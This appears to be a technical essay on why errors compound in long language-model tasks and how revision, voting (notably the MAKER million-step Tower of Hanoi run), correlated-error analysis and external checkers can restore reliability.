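Even when the models were told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it, their accuracy on most tasks was still well below the level without a draft. In runs where the model itself had correctly concluded that the draft was wrong, the Nemotron models did about as well as without a draft, and sometimes better. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its accuracy without a draft in such runs, so recognizing an error doesn't guarantee that a model can recover from it.

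Results from the Game of 24 suggest why. The player has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, and the fewer changes it takes to turn one tree into another, the more similar the expressions are. Even with the explicit warning, the models' new solutions were more similar to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft were, so they kept part of the structure of the draft the models had rejected.

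Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers over several rounds, each time starting from its latest answer, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy gradually declined, so the revisions must have spoilt more right answers than they corrected wrong ones, which is the opposite of what a restoring step does. The accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts improved steadily.

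### What a model learns to do after a mistake

In the first and longest phase of training, a language model predicts each token of an existing text from the text's earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen different ones. During generation, it predicts from tokens it chose itself, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Human texts contain mistakes, but they seldom show the kind a model makes followed by a good correction.

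Research on imitation learning, where a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, has studied the consequences. Suppose a learner has seen only situations that the expert reached, and takes a wrong action in these with probability ε. Its first mistake puts it in unfamiliar territory, where it may get every remaining step wrong. If that happens at step t of T, it costs up to T − t + 1 wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

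$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\bigr) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With ε = 0.1%, this is about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 20 in a 200-step task. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a bound of this kind, which grows as T²ε.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a way to replace T² with T. The learner acts, the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the learner got itself into, and the learner trains on these answers as well. The procedure then repeats. Let ε now be the learner's fault rate in situations that it reaches by itself, and suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of finishing the task for an expert who takes over. The total cost of the learner's mistakes is then roughly at most

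$$u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

With u = 5 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 0.5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 1 in a task of 200. It requires an expert who can answer for any situation, a learner flexible enough to fit all the answers, and mistakes that are easy to undo. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the total may grow as T² again.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the T² bound is often too pessimistic. They analyzed learners that maximize the log-probability of the demonstrations, as language models do when training on text. If the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, the probability that the learner's run ever departs from the expert's falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This probability doesn't have to grow with T, because longer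 demonstrations also contain more examples. If every wrong step adds the same penalty, the expected total penalty grows in proportion to T.

This result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly and that the same rule applies at every step, so a longer task doesn't require learning more. It concerns tasks of the same length as the demonstrations. Its guarantee comes from making the first mistake unlikely and doesn't cover what the learner does after one. A threshold theorem would have to cover a model with fixed weights that keeps making mistakes as the text grows ever longer.

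Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output, including its mistakes. The model writes complete answers, and training makes the choices in successful ones more likely. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and ends with a successful answer, it earns the same reward as if it had been right throughout, so it can learn to repair its work without being shown examples of repairs. But training can reinforce successful repairs only after the model has made some by chance.

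Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's learner also trained in situations that its own actions had led to, but an expert told it the right action for each. Reinforcement learning often provides only one score at the end. Chen and colleagues explain that this score gives less information about each step as the task gets longer, and that spreading the credit evenly rewards or punishes steps that didn't affect the outcome. Judging each step works better but is expensive. The survey's main example needed 800,000 human labels for a set of maths problems.

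Models can also be trained to respond to mistakes in a particular way. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to start from scratch after judging a draft wrong. This improved accuracy, as did having the model rewrite or filter the drafts beforehand, but neither method fully restored the accuracy the models had without a draft.

### Training on faulty examples

A model's reaction to mistakes may also depend on what follows them in its training text. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained a small model with 410 million parameters on step-by-step calculations that they had damaged on purpose. They did this in two ways:

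- With static noise, they first worked out the whole calculation correctly and then changed random digits. A wrong digit has no effect on later lines.
- With dynamic noise, they changed numbers during the calculation, so that later lines build on the wrong values.

The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when static noise corrupted 70% of the digits in every worked example, and it failed only at 90%. Digit frequencies help explain this. If all nine wrong digits are equally likely, then at 70% corruption the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one only about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits appear equally often, so the model has nothing to learn from. The limit for noisy gates with q symbols, (q−1)/q, is also 90% when q = 10.

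Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model tolerates errors by drawing on several earlier steps, some of which are still intact. They never corrupted the numbers to be added, so part of the context was always reliable. Dynamic noise did more harm even at lower levels, because it makes every line after a mistake unreliable.

The two kinds of noise match the two rules for what to do after a mistake. In text with static noise, the lines after a wrong digit ignore it and return to the truth. In text with dynamic noise, the calculation continues consistently from the wrong value. The experiment doesn't show that training on static noise produces models that repair their own mistakes, because it measured how well the model learned to add, without planting mistakes in its output to see how it would respond. Models that only saw noisy examples in a prompt were more sensitive to static noise than models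 trained on such examples.

### Taking text back

All the difficulties with wrong text in the context arise because generation only adds tokens. Some researchers have changed this rule.

*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for a model to revise its last two tokens. After generating both, the model resamples the first given the second, then resamples the second given the new first. It learns to do this by training on text in which some tokens have swapped places, so that it has to predict a token from the tokens before it and the one right after it.

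Seeing the next token makes prediction easier, but it isn't certain that the revised pair will be better. Let a be the model's error in predicting a token from earlier text alone, and b its error when it also sees the following token. If a is about the same for both tokens, the theorem of Gat and colleagues gives revision a lower bound on error than ordinary generation when

$$\kappa\,\frac{a+b}{2a} < 1.$$

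The factor κ is at least 1, and is large if the original pair still influences the result after many revisions. If b is half of a, κ has to be below 1.33. Pairs of tokens that strongly predict each other have a large κ. For example, if a model has written "San Francisco" where "New York" would be right, choosing the first word again based on "Francisco" will give "San".

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using the new method for the last tenth, and report relative gains of about 10% on coding and reasoning tests. Much of the gain came from the training rather than the revision. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, a conventionally trained version scored 25.6%, while the new model scored 27.4% without revision and 28.6% with revision at its best setting. The corresponding scores on GSM8K were 35.2%, 35.5% and 37.5%. Results for the programming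 language PHP got worse. A window of three tokens was no better in practice than a window of two, so the method may correct a mistake the model has just made but can't correct a total it wrote a thousand tokens earlier.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that erases much longer pieces. It divides an answer into segments, by default eight of 1,024 tokens each. After each segment, the software calculates the model's uncertainty from how widely its probabilities were spread over different tokens. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the software deletes the segment and the model writes it again from the same starting point. The software deletes a segment at most five times, then keeps the next version regardless of the uncertainty.

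Erasing has a great advantage over correcting, which a small change to the repair balance makes clear. Suppose that a new segment is wrong with the same probability w as the one it replaces. After one round of erasing, the wrong fraction is

$$w' = w - w(1-w)(d-f).$$

This is an improvement whenever d is greater than f, however rare mistakes are. A false alarm does little harm, because the new segment is about as good as the old one. With the earlier values, w = 1%, d = 80% and f = 2%, the wrong fraction falls to 0.23%, whereas correcting in place raised it to 1.43%. But the formula assumes the second attempt is independent of the first. If the text so far leads the model to the same mistake every time, erasing won't help.

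Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in this way and compared them with models trained by four other reinforcement learning methods. At both sizes, their models had higher average accuracy than all the others on all seven maths benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the larger model solved 57.5% of problems on average, against 53.8% for the best alternative. Part of the gain may come simply from having more attempts, since accuracy was only 54.3% with a limit of one deletion per segment.

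The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 tries improved less consistently. The erasing method was clearly best in five of the 14 comparisons, tied in five and behind in four. It seems mainly to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, as one would expect if a second attempt corrects chance errors but not errors caused by a wrong rule.

Sixteen segments of 512 tokens gave the best results and two segments of 4,096 gave the worst, presumably because a mistake in a longer segment can affect more tokens before the check.

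But the check measures uncertainty, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. If the model puts nearly all the probability on 9 after "3 plus 5 is", the uncertainty is low, so the check misses the mistake and it stays in the text permanently.

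## Can voting and checking around the model restore the guarantee?

Ordinary software can delete a model's text without leaving a trace and count votes without making mistakes. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER around these two abilities. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reports that MAKER used a small language model to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves without a single wrong move.

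### One call for every move

The puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Models that write out the whole solution in one go usually manage five or six disks but fail almost every time with more.

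In MAKER, no call produces more than one move. Each move takes the following operations:

1. The software builds a fresh prompt that contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model reasons briefly, then writes the next move and the position it leads to.
3. The software discards the reply if it is too long or breaks the required format, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging.
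4. The model answers the same prompt again and again until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the position match exactly.
5. The software copies the winning position into the next prompt and drops everything else.

The strategy works for any even number of disks. It moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves it in place. Because the strategy prescribes every move, it's always clear what counts as a fault.

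### How large a lead is enough?

Suppose that each valid reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever j is. The right answer is therefore that many times as likely to win, and since one of the two must win eventually,

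$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At p = 0.99, the odds that a step is correct are 99 to 1 with a single vote and 970,299 to 1 with a lead of three votes. The run succeeds only if all 1,048,575 steps do, so its success probability is the per-step success probability raised to that power.

| Lead k | Average votes per step at p = 0.99 | Whole run succeeds, p = 0.99 | Whole run succeeds, p = 0.999 |
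|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | practically never | practically never |
| 2 | 2.04 | practically never | 35% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 99% | over 99.99% |

The lead needs to grow only slowly with the length of the task. In a run of s steps, the expected number of wrong ones is about $s\,((1-p)/p)^k$. To keep it below some small δ, the lead has to satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(s/\delta)}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

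At p = 0.99, increasing k by one allows a run 99 times as long. Each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes to reach a lead of k, and a run of s steps takes about sk/(2p − 1) votes. Since k grows as ln s, the total number of votes grows as s ln s. The votes on one step can run in parallel, and then the time grows only in proportion to s.

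Gács and Gál's lower bound on the size of reliable circuits also contains such a logarithm, for much the same reason. But their bound counts noisy gates, including those that take the votes, whereas MAKER tallies its votes with software that doesn't fail, so the bound doesn't show that MAKER is as efficient as possible. Reliable counting also lets MAKER tolerate much more noise than von Neumann's first construction. The formula for MAKER works for any p above one half, while von Neumann's construction needs ε below 0.0073.

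Small steps keep the cost down. If each call had to produce m moves, a reply would be entirely correct only with probability pᵐ, and exact matches between replies would become rare. Meyerson and colleagues show that, for the same vote lead, producing m moves per call multiplies the cost by $1/p^{m-1}$. At p = 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

### The million-move run

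Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on random samples of moves, then chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without trained reasoning, because they expected it to give a 95% chance of success at a low price. A move needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. They set the temperature to 0 for the first vote and 0.1 for later votes, and discarded replies of more than 750 tokens. All 1,048,575 moves were right. With an error rate of around one in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of getting every move right, so the result was likely if the votes were nearly independent.

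The errors weren't fully independent. At that error rate, the first two votes should both be wrong on only about one move in the whole run. It happened much more often when the software accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. Red-flagging, which discards such replies, removed part of the excess. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misapplied a rule early on, found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit. One error can still lead to others within a reply, but in MAKER this ends when the software discards the reply.

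In an earlier test that looked more reassuring, GPT-4.1 mini went through the same 10,000 moves twice and got no move wrong both times. But at one error in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test could rule out little more than the possibility that over a quarter of the errors in one run recur in the other.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The prompt lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in the published wrong replies, the model read one of these lists from the wrong end. It took disk 14 for the top disk, when the top disk was disk 2, and put disk 13 on that peg. One reply had the 13 at the start of the list and another had it at the end, so the software counted them as different answers. This split the votes for the same mistake and helped the right answer win. Later samples kept increasing the right answer's lead, so the model's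 most likely answer was right, even though the move was hard.

### Cutting the feedback

MAKER can use such a simple formula because the model never receives its earlier replies. Its only information about the history is the previous move and the current position, so the limit on the fault rate has to hold only for every such pair. The measured error rate also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. Unlike the sliding window of Sinha and colleagues, MAKER takes a vote before it passes anything on.

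If a wrong position wins a vote, however, MAKER doesn't repair it. The next call continues from that position, as Serval's counter did. The recovery rate is zero, so the guarantee comes entirely from making the first wrong result very unlikely, which is why the lead has to grow with the length of the run.

The task also came with three things that most tasks lack: a correct plan, a division into small steps, and a compact state. A single line of text can hold the position of 20 disks, and together with the previous move it contains everything that matters about the past. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate the effect of passing on an incomplete state. If each handoff multiplies the chance of success by $e^{-h}$, then a run of L single-step calls succeeds with probability at most

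$$e^{-(L-1)h},$$

however good the voting is. A loss of 0.1% per handoff leaves at most a 37% chance after 1,000 steps and practically none after a million. Summaries of a half-finished program or a legal case probably lose more than that.

Longer prompts have drawbacks too. Anchan and Sen gave a 20-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got the number wrong about 5% of the time at every length, but the share of replies without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. At the greatest length, 47 of the 51 replies without this line still had the right number. A malformed reply therefore does not always indicate confused reasoning, though it often did in MAKER. Discarding such replies would waste calls but hardly reduce accuracy.

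### When the most likely answer is wrong

The voting formula assumes that p is above one half at every step. Suppose that one step in 100,000 breaks this assumption because the model's most likely answer is wrong. A run of 1,048,575 steps then contains about ten such steps. If voting requires a large lead, the wrong answer wins at nearly all of them, so the run succeeds only if it happens to contain none. The probability of that is about 3 in 100,000.

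More votes make an error more likely at any step where one wrong answer is more probable than the right one. For example, each independent vote might have a 40% chance of going to the right answer and a 60% chance of going to a single wrong answer. If the first answer to lead by k votes wins, the right answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and 1.7% at k = 10.

The perfect run suggests that steps on which the wrong answer is sure to win are very rare in this puzzle. At 95% confidence, they make up fewer than about one move in 350,000. But nobody has shown anything similar for tasks whose rules don't fit in a few lines, and any comparable guarantee would require a rate well below one in a million.

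Anchan and Sen prove a more general result about majority votes. They assume that each question has its own failure rate and that, given this rate, votes on the question are independent. As the number of votes grows, the majority becomes right on every question with a failure rate below one half and wrong on every question with a rate above it. The overall error probability therefore approaches the share of questions with rates above one half, plus half the share with rates of exactly one half. This limit is an error floor that more votes cannot lower.

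The average correlation between votes doesn't determine the error floor. In one example, single answers are wrong 5.5% of the time and the correlation between two answers is 0.12. The floor could still be anywhere from zero to about 3%, depending on whether the shared failures are spread thinly over many questions or concentrated on a few.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, fill this gap with an assumption about the shape of the dependence. In their model, each vote depends on a score that is partly common to the whole committee and partly specific to the voter, and both parts follow bell curves. The common part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. If every voter is right with probability p, the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote is

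$$\varepsilon^\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x.

The estimates of ρ come from 174,384 votes collected from 28 models. The models judged whether evidence supports a claim, whether a maths solution is right, whether a program is correct, and whether an answer is true. For repeated samples from one model at a temperature of 0.7, the median estimate of ρ was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, so a vote among three samples barely helped. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6.

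| Error rate of one voter | Infinite committee, ρ = 0.2 | Infinite committee, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| 5% | 0.012% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.00001% | 0.13% |

If a single voter is wrong 1% of the time, ρ must be below about 0.24 for the floor to be under one in a million. That figure comes from extending the bell curve far beyond the range of the data, so it's only a rough guide.

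MAKER also took repeated samples from one model, but had much less trouble with shared errors than these estimates suggest, probably because its task was different. GPT-4.1 mini could make every move correctly and only occasionally made a mistake, whereas a model that has learned a popular misconception will accept it in every sample. Li and Hai's voters also had only two options, so all the wrong votes went to the same answer. The correlation between votes therefore has to be measured for each task, because a low value on one is weak evidence about another.

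### Do different models make different mistakes?

A committee of different models should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models still make the same mistake. They used multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

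Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. A committee of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than one of mediocre models, although each member is wrong less often.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and the answer key can be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and flaws in the test caused part of the agreement.

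The agreement rate also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and agree on 60% of their joint errors. If their errors are independent, the measure is about 3%. If they miss exactly the same questions, it is 60%, and voting helps much less.

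Some designs assume that models make independent errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several models carry out each small step and vote, and it justifies the assumption by giving them different random seeds and temperatures. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time, five agents have a majority error of about 0.11%. With ρ = 0.6, Li and Hai's formula gives 1.7% even for an unlimited number of agents, about 15 times as much. Patel and colleagues also discuss correlated errors, but the 0.11% depends on independence. A random seed changes which answer the software draws from the model's distribution, but it can't correct a distribution that favors the wrong answer. For example, majority voting barely improved running sums in Sinha and colleagues' work.

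### Models as judges

A system can examine the reasoning behind votes instead of just counting them. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange several agents' solutions in a tree that branches where their reasoning diverges. An auditing model then compares the next few steps of each branch and picks the better one. Its training examples included some in which the more popular branch was wrong.

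When the majority is wrong and a minority is right, a majority vote scores zero by definition. The auditor chose the right answer in 65% of such cases on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. Over all problems in the main experiments, its gain over majority voting was much smaller, about three percentage points on average. Cases with a right minority are only part of the total, and an auditor can also overrule a majority that was right. If no agent finds the right answer, the auditor cannot choose it.

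A judging model may also share the errors it should detect. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, counting an answer as right when it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

### Checkers with different weaknesses

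A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof by fixed rules, isn't prone to the same errors as a language model. Neither is a computer that runs code against a test. How much such a checker can help depends mainly on how often it accepts wrong answers.

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability b and rejects a right one with probability f, and that the model tries again after every rejection. An attempt produces an accepted wrong answer with probability (1−p)b and an accepted right one with probability p(1−f). The answer that finally passes is therefore wrong with probability

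$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{(1-p)\,b+p\,(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the model retries until the checker accepts an answer, the accepted answer is wrong 0.12% of the time, compared with 10% without the checker. False rejections add attempts but hardly affect accuracy. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the accepted answer is always right, even if the model is right far less than half the time. A model that is right 30% of the time then needs 3.3 attempts on average, assuming the checker never rejects a right answer.

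This makes a checker useful where voting fails. For the ten steps in a million-step run at which the right answer has only a 40% chance, all ten come out right about 98% of the time if b = 0.1% and the checker never rejects a right answer.

A checker alone isn't enough for the other million steps, though. At p = 0.99 and b = 0.1%, it would let about ten wrong answers through. To get the whole run right with 95% probability, b would have to be below about one in 200,000. It's easier to combine the two methods and count only votes that pass the check, which gives

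$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,(1-f)}\right)^k}.$$

With the same p and b and no false rejections, a lead of two is enough for a 99.99% chance of success over the whole run.

This formula again assumes independence, this time between the checker's decisions on different attempts. But a test suite that never tries 29 February accepts the same leap-year bug every time. Reliability then depends on how often the model and the checker have a weakness at the same step. If the model's most likely answer is wrong on one step in 100,000, and the checker has an unrelated blind spot on one step in 1,000, both occur together on one step in 100 million. A million-step run has about a 1% chance of including such a step. So the votes don't have to be fully independent of each other, as long as the checker's blind spots are unrelated to the model's.

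If the checker's blind spots are related to the model's, much of the benefit disappears. Anchan and Sen describe this with a probability ρ that the checker fails for the same reason as the model, which reduces the fraction of errors it detects from q to q(1−ρ). If q = 95% and each detected error gets one independent retry, a step's error rate of 1% falls to 0.06% when ρ = 0, but only to 0.53% when ρ = 0.5. Tests that a model writes for its own program are a likely example, because if the program is based on a misreading of the specification, the tests probably are too.

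| Kind of task | Possible checker | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof assistant | A valid proof of a statement that nobody intended |
| Programming | Unit tests | A bug that no test triggers |
| Calculation | Running the calculation as code | The wrong formula, calculated correctly |
| Puzzles and scheduling | A program that checks the rules | A legal move that leads away from the goal |
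| Advice, essays, most research | A person or another model | Any error that the reader shares |

MAKER already contains a small checker of this kind, a format check that rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A further check that the disks on every peg get smaller towards the top would have rejected both published wrong answers on move 10,241. It wouldn't catch a legal but wrong move, such as moving the smallest disk anticlockwise.

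A checker that never accepts a wrong answer turns wrong answers into missing ones, which are much easier to handle because a single correct answer is enough to fill the gap. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of agent networks that use such checkers. It treats MAKER's success as support for the general architecture, but notes that MAKER relies on random votes instead of strict logical checks. The theory doesn't cover debates between models, where a message can be persuasive and wrong.

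### Objections and less regular tasks

A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so using millions of calls to a language model seems unnecessary. Meyerson and colleagues reply that the puzzle is only a test of how far a model's ability to carry out steps can scale. This is reasonable for a test, but it leaves open how many useful tasks have steps that are simple enough for voting yet too hard for ordinary code. They answer the objection that real tasks can tolerate a few errors by saying that some safety-critical tasks can't.

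A more serious objection is that people supplied the plan. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, suggests that reliability may depend less on how models think than on how their work is structured. But finding a good structure can be the hardest part of a task. In a software project, for example, a model that plans the third part without knowing the details of the first may produce something that doesn't fit, and voting wouldn't help if every sample lacked the same information.

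Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report a first attempt to overcome it. In a more general version of MAKER, GPT-4.1 mini itself splits a problem into two simpler ones, specifies how to combine their solutions, and repeats this for each part. Other calls vote on the proposed splits and solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication is a regular task with a well-known method, so this is only a small step towards open-ended work.

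They also accept that their analysis assumes independent errors, and that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long run. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that a mistake triggered by one wording doesn't recur. This could well help with misreadings like the one on move 10,241, but it's unlikely to correct an error the model makes under every wording.

There doesn't seem to be a published replication of the full method on a less regular task. The closest test so far is Anchan and Sen's, in which a model tracks an account balance through a long list of transactions. Some entries release or reverse an earlier transaction and identify it only by a code, so the balance alone isn't enough to continue. The researchers compared one agent that kept its whole history with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next.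 They predicted from separate measurements that the chain would do better on lists of more than about ten transactions. It did so at all three lengths they tried, 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. The experiment supports cutting the context on a task with some long-range dependence, but it didn't include MAKER's voting on every step, and its longest list had only 100 transactions, compared with MAKER's million moves.

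Anchan and Sen also discuss an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which GPT-5 had to work out the results of investors' transactions from long tables of prices. Voting over several complete answers gave a score of 57. When an expert designed how to divide the work, the score rose to 96.5, while frameworks that organised the work automatically gained at most 6.6 points. The same design raised the older GPT-4o only from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it failed too often even on the small steps.
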